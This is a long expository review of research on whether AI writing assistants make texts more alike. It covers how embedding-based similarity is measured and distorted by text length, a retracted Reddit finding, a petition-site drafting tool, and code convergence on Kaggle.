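Even a single model tends to repeat itself. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that when one model answered the same request many times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models and 12 topics. The two studies used different requests, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but they show little sign that newer models give more varied answers.

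Much of a similarity score of 0.8 comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with clearly different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. The models' answers were therefore more alike than the shared request would explain, though by less than the raw score suggests.

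Different models' answers also overlap. The 50 most similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind* came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would have come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, and from only one if no two models wrote alike, so the result is closer to separate styles than to a single shared one. Someone who switched assistants would probably get noticeably different wording but some of the same recurring ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that different models' ideas stayed close together and leaned strongly toward digital technology, even when the instructions encouraged novelty.

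It is harder to say whether people are more varied than the models. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. But this gap may not exist for every kind of request, and reliable human answers are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather human answers for comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of the ones they received.

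Kumar and colleagues tested whether a second assistant restores variety. Some participants had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same chat, each with its own role. For an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The similarity of these participants' ideas was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.735 for people who wrote alone. However, the difference from the single-assistant group could be due to chance (P = 0.065).

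The different roles may have mattered more than the different models, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects because no group had two models with the same role or one model in two roles. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests that instructions alone can do much to keep stories diverse. It repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with plots written under ten different personas, and the stories stayed as diverse as those of people who had no help. The designers of both experiments deliberately varied the help, whereas competing email services have no particular reason to make their suggestions differ from one another's.

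## How similarity between texts is measured, and how the measure misleads

Most evidence of convergence in writing comes from mean pairwise similarity. This measure rises when people write more alike, but it can also rise because they write longer texts or discuss the same news. In one study of six million Reddit comments, text length accounted for most of the apparent effect.

### From texts to a single score

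An encoder, the neural network that produces the embeddings, gives each text several hundred numbers, which act as the coordinates of an arrow. Two texts count as similar if their arrows point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₖyₖ) / (length of x × length of y)

where x₁ to xₖ are the numbers in the first list and y₁ to yₖ those in the second. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. For example, the short lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) describe arrows of length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96.

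A group of *n* texts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the group's score is the average over all of them:

mean pairwise similarity = (sum of the cosines of all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a guide to a widely used software library, compares three sentences. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" have a cosine similarity of 0.67, though they share no words. "He drove to the stadium" scores 0.10 with the first and 0.14 with the second. The mean across the three pairs is about 0.30. If the third sentence were a copy of the first, the mean would be 0.78.

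A similarity score can't show whether texts share ideas or only style. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) notes that embeddings combine meaning and style, and that researchers have millions of encoders to choose from. Burtch tested what his measures responded to by generating programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. His encoder placed programs with the same method close together, while a measure based on word counts placed programs with the same variable names close together. Such a clean test is rarely possible with ordinary prose, because ideas and wording are harder to vary separately.

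### Why longer texts look more alike

With some encoders, a similarity of 0.9 is normal for unrelated texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) compared random pairs of Reddit comments using three encoders. The average similarity was 0.11 with mpnet and 0.52 with BGE, both of which were trained to judge sentence similarity. It was 0.92 with DeBERTa, a general language model without that training. DeBERTa's vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so differences in content can change the score only slightly.

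Length affects it a good deal. DeBERTa produces a list of numbers for every token, and researchers often average these lists to get one for the whole text. Suppose each token's list consists of a part common to all texts plus random variation. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation, so long texts end up closer to the common part and to one another. In this simple model, the similarity of two unrelated texts of *L* tokens is roughly

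1 / (1 + *v*/*L*)

where *v* is the size of the variation relative to the common part. If *v* is 1, similarity is 0.91 for texts of ten tokens and 0.99 for texts of 150, even though the longer texts have no more content in common.

To test this on real text, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, mean similarity rose at every step, from 0.904 to 0.968. The rise is smaller than in the simple model, probably because the words of a comment share a subject and don't vary independently. BGE's score rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612, so training a model for similarity doesn't by itself prevent the problem. Only mpnet's score stayed fairly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151.

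*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) finds that long texts score as much more similar to one another if they move between subjects than if they keep to one, so length is only part of the explanation. Comparing only texts of equal length should remove most of the distortion, but some could remain if one group's messages cover more subjects than the other's.

### The Reddit finding that disappeared

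In August 2026 Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. The comments came from two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The similarity score for conservatives' comments appeared to jump by 0.0081, but cutting the same comments from 150 words to ten changes the score by 0.064, about eight times as much.

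Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stayed about the same length. Similarity fell along with length and then levelled off. The statistical model extended the earlier decline beyond December 2022, so the levelling off counted as a rise.

Liu and Shu measured how much of the result could come from length alone. They replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month, which kept the lengths but removed any link to who was writing, when, or about what. In their sample, the difference between the two groups' changes was 0.0089 with the original method and 0.0072, or 81% as large, with the random comments.

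Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew the claim and repeated the analysis with mpnet. To correct for length, Liu sorted comments into five length bands, calculated mean similarity within each band and averaged the five results. The conservative shift fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.48, so a rise as large as the original one is unlikely. The corrected difference between the two camps was also close to zero, but that test could reliably detect only a very large difference, so a modest one remains possible.

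One change survived the correction. Comments by left-wing and right-wing users became more like each other between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### The same error on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu then analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Measured with the encoder DeBERTa, similarity on two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Random answers of matching length showed larger rises, of 1.9 and 2.1. Once Liu and Shu accounted for length, no encoder showed convergence on the technical sites.

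Here the false result arose because the average answer length had grown, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. The direction of the error also depends on the encoder. With mpnet, similarity between answers fell as length increased, up to about 40 words.

The same mistake is possible with email, because a drafting tool can turn two lines into three paragraphs and a suggested reply can replace a paragraph with two words. Either change in length could affect the similarity score, regardless of what the messages said.

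### Which studies are exposed

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure convergence or diversity, and rated how exposed each was to this problem. The table shows how many they put at medium risk or higher.

| Type of encoder | Comparisons at one time | Comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Trained for sentence similarity | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
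| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Half of the comparisons over time, including some that use suitable encoders, are vulnerable to the effect of text length, because the length of people's texts changes for many reasons. The petition study by Corpus and colleagues is one of these vulnerable comparisons. A high rating means that length could have produced the result, and only re-analyzing the data can show whether it did.

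Randomized experiments with suitable encoders were found to be low-risk, because any general drift in length affects both groups equally. The assistant itself can still change how much people write, so length is still worth checking.

### A correction that reverses the result

Liu and Shu checked one of their low ratings by re-analysing the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which some writers could ask GPT-4 for ideas. With ordinary embeddings, stories by writers offered one idea were 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations more alike than unaided stories across all three encoders. The assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer. When length was held constant, the effect with DeBERTa was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (0.21 standard deviations on a related measure, P = 0.06).

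Researchers commonly deal with crowded embeddings by subtracting the average embedding of all the texts from each one, which removes the direction they share. They often then rescale each result to length 1. When Liu and Shu did both, the effect reversed under every encoder, and the assisted stories appeared 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike than the unaided ones.

Stories can be pictured as towns on a map, with the average of all the stories at the centre. Two assisted stories lie one kilometre from the centre, one to the east and one to the west, so they are two kilometres apart. Two unaided stories lie ten kilometres from the centre, in directions 60 degrees apart, so they are ten kilometres apart. Rescaling keeps only each town's direction from the centre, so the assisted pair has a cosine of −1 and the unaided pair has a cosine of 0.5. The measure therefore rates the assisted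 stories as less similar, even though they are closer together.

In Doshi and Hauser's study, the assisted stories lay nearer the overall average, partly because about two thirds of the stories came from writers who had access to AI. Rescaling stretched the short arrows from that average to the assisted stories, which magnified small differences that were largely noise.

Subtracting the average alone leaves the distances between points unchanged, because it moves every point by the same amount. Liu and Shu therefore measured the squared distance from each story to the centre of its own group, without rescaling, and the convergence reappeared at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Suggestions tend to be typical phrases, so assisted messages may also lie near the average, where rescaling distorts the result most.

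### When everyone is writing about the same thing

People who discuss the same event use related words even if each person has a distinctive style. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance and tracked how similar comments from different Reddit threads were in the weeks around each one. Similarity rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly variation in the week of an event and the week after. None of 500 sets of randomly chosen weeks showed a rise that large. The effect was gone by the sixth week.

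Liu and Shu then removed the strongest direction in each week's embeddings, as a rough stand-in for the main topic. The remaining similarity did not rise around the events, and neither did similarity among replies to the same post. People seem to have been writing about the same thing without sounding more alike. But a single direction can't fully separate topic from style, and Liu and Shu present the test as a demonstration of the problem rather than a solution.

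The largest jump in text similarity on r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. In a simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT, that week would count as evidence of convergence in the AI era. Email has similar surges, such as season's greetings in December.

### Counting words and phrases

Word counts avoid the peculiarities of embeddings but have other problems. The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "A rose is a rose", an example from Covington Innovations, has three different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.6. The ratio falls as texts get longer because writers reuse words.

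The moving-average type-token ratio reduces this problem by sliding a window of fixed size through the text, one word at a time, and averaging the ratios it finds:

moving-average ratio = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₘ) / (*n* × *m*)

where *n* is the number of words in the window, *m* is the number of window positions, and V₁ to Vₘ are the numbers of different words at each position. With a three-word window, "A rose is a rose" scores a perfect 1, because the repeated words never fall inside the same window. Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, warns of this blind spot and notes that words near the beginning and end of a text count less. The usual window is 50 words, which is longer than many emails.

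Lexical diversity measures variety within a text. If everyone sent the same richly worded email, each copy would score well. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), AI-written texts scored about 12% higher than human ones, but they could still be very similar to one another. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian writers' vocabulary grew more varied while their essays became more alike.

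Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, measured variety within and between 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary within papers became more varied after 2023. They count this as evidence against convergence, but it is hardly that, because papers can each use more varied words and still become more alike. They tested convergence more directly by measuring the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. This share ranged from 0.37% to 0.41% between 2009 and 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and began before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that AI made the papers more alike.

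Counting shared phrases detects repeated wording but misses the same idea expressed in different words. Boilerplate can also distort the count. An early version of the analysis by Kosch and colleagues showed a false decline in shared phrasing because the publisher's permission notice appeared in many of the 2020 papers and few of the 2019 ones. In email, signatures, legal disclaimers and quoted messages could cause the same error.

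Another approach is to compress all the texts together in one file, since texts that repeat one another compress more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends this as a quick measure of repetition, but warns that scores for texts of different lengths are not comparable. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest is a crude fix and discards much of the writing.

### Excess words and the spread of styles

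Some words became suddenly more common after ChatGPT's release, and researchers use the excess to estimate how many texts had help from AI. Suppose a share β of papers had such help. If a word appears in a share p(AI) of those papers and p(human) of the others, its overall share is

*q* = (1 − β) × p(human) + β × p(AI)

Researchers estimate p(human), the share of texts that would contain a given word without AI assistance, by extending the trend from before ChatGPT. They don't know p(AI), the share of AI-assisted texts that contain the word, but it can't exceed 1. If *q* is the share of all texts that contain the word, then β, the share written with AI assistance, must be at least (*q* − p(human)) / (1 − p(human)). In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report that "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December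 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. At least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts were therefore written with AI assistance. By combining many such words, they estimate that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance by the end of 2025.

This method measures use of AI rather than similarity between texts, since two papers can both contain a marker word such as "these" and have little else in common. It can still show convergence in the use of particular words. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the rates were nearly the same.

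The markers also go out of date as people copy or avoid them. In the conference papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Suggested replies would be even harder to detect this way, because phrases like "Sounds good" were common long before software suggested them.

Another method is to score each text on stylistic features and measure how widely the scores vary. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used features such as the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of these scores fell in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, although in the abstracts it had already been falling.

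Falling variance in stylistic features can reveal a loss of unusual styles even when texts share no phrases. But several of these features depend on length, so their variance can also shrink because text lengths become more similar. This happened in Liu's Reddit data. The spread of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a comment's words are, closely followed the spread of comment lengths, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 for the two camps. Among comments of similar length, the spread of entropy did not drop in either camp when ChatGPT was released.

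### What to check in a claim of convergence

A study should report how long the texts were in each group and period, and what similarity score random texts of the same lengths would get. Calculating that score takes little extra work because researchers can reuse the embeddings they already have. The study should also report the average score of unrelated texts, so readers can tell whether 0.9 is high.

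A comparison over time should also be tested with other dates. Liu tried every day from April 2019 to October 2025 as the turning point. On the corrected measure, about four in ten of those dates produced a larger difference between conservatives and progressives than ChatGPT's release date did. Starting the data in 2021 instead of 2019 increased the conservative shift from 0.13 to 0.61 standard deviations, but left-wing users of the same forum shifted even more.

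A P-value just below 0.05 deserves particular caution in these designs. Liu and Shu simulated forums in which neither content nor length changed, and the usual test still showed an effect in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%. A finding of no effect also needs scrutiny, and should be reported with the smallest effect the study could have detected.

Readers should look for agreement between different measures of similarity, preferably from more than one encoder and with the dominant topic separated out. Agreement between statistical methods is less reassuring. Liu's original result held up under several of them because they all analysed the same flawed score.

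## What happens on real platforms, to wording and to ideas

On the public platforms researchers have studied, people's wording has become more alike since AI writing tools arrived. There is much less evidence that people are choosing the same subjects or solving problems in the same way. The best evidence comes from a petition site that gave its drafting tool to some countries before others. Studies of stories, news, code and web pages cover more writing but separate the effect of AI from other changes less cleanly.

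### A drafting tool on a petition site

Change.org lets anyone publish a petition and collect signatures and comments. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. After six months of tests, the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, but Australia didn't get it until late December. Two employees told Corpus and colleagues that internal logistics caused the delay. For eleven weeks, then, access differed between the countries for a reason unrelated to how people there wrote petitions.

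Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main analysis uses about 362,000 of them, all in English and from those four countries. The method is difference-in-differences, which compares how a group that got a new tool changed with how a group without it changed over the same period:

effect = (change in the countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

Petition length shows why the subtraction matters. Across the four countries, the median petition grew by 91 words, from 110 before the tests to 201 during the eleven weeks. The tool's estimated effect is only 54 words, or 49% of the earlier median. The difference suggests that Australian petitions were getting longer too, perhaps because some Australians were already using ChatGPT.

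The method assumes that the countries would have kept changing in parallel if nobody had received the tool. Their trends in length, vocabulary and support were parallel during the 65 weeks before the tests, and a check using a made-up launch date in October 2022 found no effect. But the main estimates depend on a single comparison country, so anything peculiar to Australia in late 2023 would distort them. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were different, so the researchers used them only in a secondary analysis, which gave similar results.

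Before the tool was introduced, fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share later rose to between 4% and 5%, jumping in October in the three countries with early access and around December in Australia. It is hard to think of a cause other than the tool that would fit this timing.

To estimate how many people used the tool, Corpus and colleagues trained software to recognise its drafts. In the last of the eleven weeks, the software labelled 68% of petitions as AI-generated where the tool was available and 28% in Australia. Some of these were false positives, since the software also flagged about 9% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But the Australian share was well above 9%, so the study compares heavy AI use with lighter use. A comparison with no AI use would probably show larger effects.

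The petitions also became about one and a half school grades harder to read, and their vocabulary became more varied. Mean pairwise similarity rose 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. People kept petitioning about schools, crime, films and local planning in much the same proportions, so a narrower range of topics does not explain the rise in similarity.

Change.org could change the writing across its whole site at once because every draft came from the same model with the same hidden instructions. In mid-2024 it briefly switched to a different language model, and the typical petition became much shorter. American spelling and vocabulary became more common in British, Canadian and Australian petitions after Change.org introduced the tool, apparently because the tool often wrote in American English even when the user had typed in another variety.

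### Whether longer petitions explain the similarity

Subtracting the change in Australia removes any general drift in length, but not the length that the tool itself added. Longer texts can score as more similar without having more in common. Corpus and colleagues ran many further checks, but none compares the similarity of petitions of equal length. They also added the similarity analysis after registering their plans.

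The Reddit tests by Liu and Shu allow a rough estimate of the effect of length. With one of their encoders, BGE, similarity rose by about 0.04 each time comment length doubled. With another, mpnet, it hardly changed. Going from 110 to 164 words is a little over half a doubling, so length would account for about 0.02 of the 0.056 if the petition study's encoder behaved like BGE, and almost none if it behaved like mpnet.

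That encoder was a commercial one from OpenAI, and it may respond to length differently from both. The median also understates how much the petitions' length changed, because very short ones became much rarer and the most common length rose from under 45 words to between 200 and 228. Length may therefore explain more of the rise than the rough estimate suggests. But at least some of the convergence is real, because the spread of "implement" is evidence of shared wording that doesn't depend on embeddings.

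Petitions about government and public safety could help to settle the question. The tool had no clear effect on their length, probably because they were already long, so if they also became more alike, added length could not be the reason. Corpus and colleagues report the vocabulary and readability of these petitions but not their similarity. The petitions are public, so other researchers could calculate it.

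### Better writing but no more support

Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions, about half of them written before the tool was introduced. On a scale from 1 to 5, average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 and average persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12. These before-and-after comparisons don't use Australia as a control, but the differences are large.

The better-written petitions did not win more support. Relative to Australia, the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 points. This second fall is statistically significant if the researchers group the data by month when calculating uncertainty (P = 0.001), but not if they group it by country (P = 0.07). The results are good evidence that the tool didn't help and weak evidence that it did harm.

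The number of people writing petitions stayed about the same, so an influx of careless newcomers probably didn't hide a benefit. Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Those who had the tool only for their second petition made it 39% longer than their first, compared with 6% for people who never had the tool. The odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% from the first petition to the second among people who gained the tool, and by 17.5% among people who never had it. The researchers connect the 25% fall with AI, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

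Corpus and colleagues suggest several reasons why better prose brought no benefit, though the data can't separate them. The tool may not supply the local knowledge that makes a petition convincing, and titles did become slightly less concrete after it arrived. Readers may have suspected AI, although the site didn't tell them that petitions might be AI-written. Or writers may have felt less attached to a text they hadn't written and so done less to promote it, which matters because most signatures come through friends, social networks and news coverage.

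After the tool was introduced, well-written petitions were also no longer more likely than others to attract a comment. Good writing may previously have been a sign that someone had put effort into the campaign. Careful wording could stop being a sign of effort in emails too, though recipients usually know the sender and have other ways to judge how much they care.

### How rewriting narrows style

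*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Sourati and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, covers a much larger body of writing, with more than 880,000 texts. Most are Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, which the researchers used to follow trends over time. The paper also reports an experiment on 2,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT, in which language models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

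For the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". They scored each version's complexity by averaging several measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, then compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

Rewriting usually narrowed the variation, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 rephrased the stories, the variance of their scores fell by half. When Gemini rephrased them, it fell by only 16%, a drop that could be due to chance. In one case the variance rose by 23%, when Llama 3 rewrote the abstracts with "the best syntax and grammar", though this could also be due to chance.

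This experiment shows what happens to a collection of texts if everyone accepts the model's version in full, as someone might after pressing a button that polishes an email. No writers took part, and people who restore some of their own phrasing would keep more of the variety.

The trends over time fit the experiment but are less convincing. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. On Reddit, the variance showed no clear trend before ChatGPT and declined afterwards. In the local news articles, it dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, when few contributors can have been using it, so something else may have caused at least part of that drop.

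Sourati and colleagues also tested whether a rise in AI-written text, as judged by detection software, predicted lower variance in later months. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit test is fragile because it uses the previous 20 months of both series as predictors but has only 83 months of data, so the model could easily fit by chance.

The rewritten texts mostly kept their content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the rewrite and the original had a similarity above 0.95. Some encoders give high scores even to unrelated texts, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated how well the rewrites preserved the information, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. Stories are a fairly easy test, since a model can rephrase them without changing what happens, whereas editing an essay can also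 change its argument.

### What the text still reveals about its writer

Sourati and colleagues tested how many clues to a writer's identity survive rewriting. They trained software to guess writers' traits from original texts, then gave it rewritten versions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, fell by an average of 0.06. Because the software was never very good at this task, its remaining lead over random guessing is more informative than the size of the drop.

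| Trait | Lead over guessing, original texts | Lead over guessing, rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.107 | 0.016 |
| Gender | 0.199 | 0.128 |
| Political party | 0.174 | 0.101 |
| Personality | 0.144 | 0.088 |
| Moral values | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Empathy | 0.116 | 0.062 |

Rewriting removed most of the software's ability to tell age and about a third of its ability to tell gender. After rewriting, its errors leaned toward judging writers to be older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. Part of the decline may come from the test, because software trained on original texts may do badly on any unfamiliar style. Software trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the clues.

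The texts were also very different from everyday messages. The results for age, gender and party come from speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, some from the nineteenth century. The personality results come from student essays, and the empathy results come from only 57 people's reactions to news articles.

Some accounts overstate the loss of particular clues. In its press release, Nature Asia lists the links between extraversion and pronouns and between loyalty and words about friends among those that rewriting weakened. The first correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and the second from 0.075 to 0.060. Both were already tiny and barely changed, but they lost statistical significance. The stronger correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

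### Code that looks more alike

Sourati and colleagues measured style and checked that content was preserved. Burtch set out to measure style and content separately, using code from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. He analysed 61,565 programs that contestants submitted to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same task, so a change of topic can't explain why their programs become more alike.

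The simplest example is 42, programmers' favourite random seed. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of programs that set a seed used 42, and by May 2026, 91.9% did. The share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (Burtch gives the later rate as 0.92 in his text, but his table of results shows that 0.92 is the increase in the rate.) The number also became more popular in machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where its share passed 70% in early 2026.

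Hardly anyone has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so the choice of seed is a good way to trace the influence of AI. Burtch trained software to recognise AI-written comments, the notes that explain what code does. Programs whose comments looked AI-written were more likely to use 42 as their seed, even when he compared programs by the same person and accounted for differences between contests.

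For the rest of the code, he used word counts to measure similarity in literal form and embeddings to measure similarity in approach. He also measured how many different directions a contest's programs varied in:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the variation that lies along direction *k*. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% of it lies along one direction and 1% along each of the others, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

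The wording of the code in a typical contest became more alike from program to program after ChatGPT's release, and its effective rank fell from about 33 to 28 on the fitted trend. The similarity and effective rank of the programs' approaches didn't change significantly. The wording also became more alike among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so newcomers who relied on AI can't account for all of the change. Conventional programs moved closer together, while the most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

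The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. Burtch's estimate for approach is uncertain enough that variety could have declined as steeply as he found it did for literal form. In contests where more programs had AI-written comments, programs were also more alike in approach, by about half as much as in literal form (P = 0.028). At most, these results suggest that literal form converged more than approach did, and that any convergence in approach was too small for this study to detect reliably over time.

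Burtch also looked at whether similarity hurts performance. Kaggle ranks contestants on public test data during a contest and decides the winner on hidden data. Across 129 contests, scores tended to drop more on the hidden data when contestants' programs were more similar. But most of this variation came from differences between the contests' tasks, and little from changes over time, so it is almost no evidence about the effect of AI.

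### The choices people specify and the choices they delegate

The details of the code support Burtch's view that people converge on the choices they delegate to an assistant, not on the ones they specify. Convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning methods, which contestants think about most, showed no significant convergence. But Burtch never saw what people asked their assistants to do, so he inferred which choices they had delegated from how important each choice seemed.

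The petition site fits the same account. Users typed a short description of a cause, and the tool supplied the length, structure, tone and verbs. Topics stayed as varied as before, while the features the tool supplied shifted in the same direction everywhere. This account would also explain the vaguer titles, since the tool can't include the name of a street or a head teacher unless the writer mentions it.

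How well code stands in for messages depends first on whether the form matters. Two programs can use different variable names and do the same thing, so the user loses nothing when names converge. In a message, the wording carries part of the meaning. "Fine", "Sounds good" and "I'd love to" all accept an invitation, but each suggests a different level of enthusiasm. Someone who delegates the phrasing of a reply therefore also delegates part of what it communicates, even if the answer is their own.

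A Kaggle program also contains hundreds of choices, which its author has weeks to reconsider, and a public ranking rewards better ideas. An email about moving a meeting may contain two or three, and its sender gains nothing from an original answer. Burtch expects ideas to converge more in such routine work, but he can't test this with his data because he excluded practice contests without prizes, where people had less reason to compete.

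What people specify and what they delegate can also change. A person who now types "say no, I'm visiting my sister" may later type only "reply to this", leaving the system to choose the reason for refusing. Even if only wording converges today, ideas could converge later, depending on how much people go on deciding for themselves.

### Traces on the open web and in academic writing

AI-written text is now common on public web pages. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on about 490,000 English-language pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026. In the final sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Many pages in that sample were older than ChatGPT, and among those published after its release, the share was over a third. The software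 also flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of how often it flags pages wrongly.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some habits of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as common, and Oxford commas rose by 63%. Use of a set of words that includes "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry" more than doubled. Comparisons of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they are still rare.

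These habits spread at different times. Use of the vocabulary grew mostly during 2023 and has been roughly level since 2024. Em dashes did not become clearly more common until 2025. Different generations of models may have different habits, which would then appear on the web in turn.

Averages can rise without most people's writing changing. Em dashes would become twice as common if a third of new pages contained four times as many as before and the other two thirds stayed the same. Like the evidence on the word "implement" in petition titles, these counts show that particular defaults can spread very widely, but they don't measure what happened to everything else on the page.

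Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI by the end of 2025, which implies far heavier use in academic writing than on the web. In the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues analysed, the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper hardly changed, although such heavy use should make it easy to find any repetition caused by a shared assistant. The abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied did become more uniform in complexity.

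The three results come from different fields, so none is a direct test of another. Together they suggest that heavy use of AI can narrow the range of styles without making texts repeat the same wording. Burtch's account would predict this, because researchers have to specify what they studied and found. People writing thank-you notes have much less to specify, so their notes could well end up more alike than abstracts do.

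### Why private messages are missing

None of these studies includes private email or text messages, mainly because outsiders can't read them. Petitions, Reddit stories and web pages are public, and Kaggle publishes its contestants' code. An email service keeps its users' messages confidential and doesn't have to let anyone analyse them.

Corpus and colleagues had no agreement to share internal data, so they could work only with what the petition site displayed publicly. They couldn't see which writers had used the tool, what those writers had typed into it, or how many had started a petition and given up. If they had studied email, they would not have had the finished texts either. Because of limits like these, they call on platforms to cooperate with researchers.

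The usual methods are also poorly suited to short messages. Sourati and colleagues excluded Reddit texts of fewer than 200 words, and Corpus and colleagues dropped petitions with fewer than five words or two sentences. Both studies would have excluded a reply such as "Sure, I'll be there". The software that recognised AI-written petitions also relied partly on their having at least 100 words. A tapped reply may be identical to one that someone typed, in which case no detector could distinguish them from the text, and only the company running the service could tell which it was.

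Success is also harder to define for a friendly email, which has no public score like a petition's signature count or a Kaggle leaderboard. Researchers could measure how quickly people answer or how often a conversation continues, but a shorter exchange might mean that the message was clear or that it was cold.

The petition results therefore apply best to other drafting tools, such as "Help me write". They apply less well to autocomplete, where the writer composes most of the message, and to suggested replies, which tend to make messages shorter. Petitions are also written to strangers, and only about 6% of the people in the study wrote more than one, so the results can't show how years of daily use affect the way people write to friends and colleagues.

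Google could run a similar comparison. It released its free drafting tools in the United States before other countries, which created the same kind of gap in access that Corpus and colleagues used. It could automatically measure the length, tone and similarity of messages among people with and without access, and publish only the averages. Outsiders would then learn how the tools had changed email without reading anyone's messages.

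## Whether suggestions change what people say and believe

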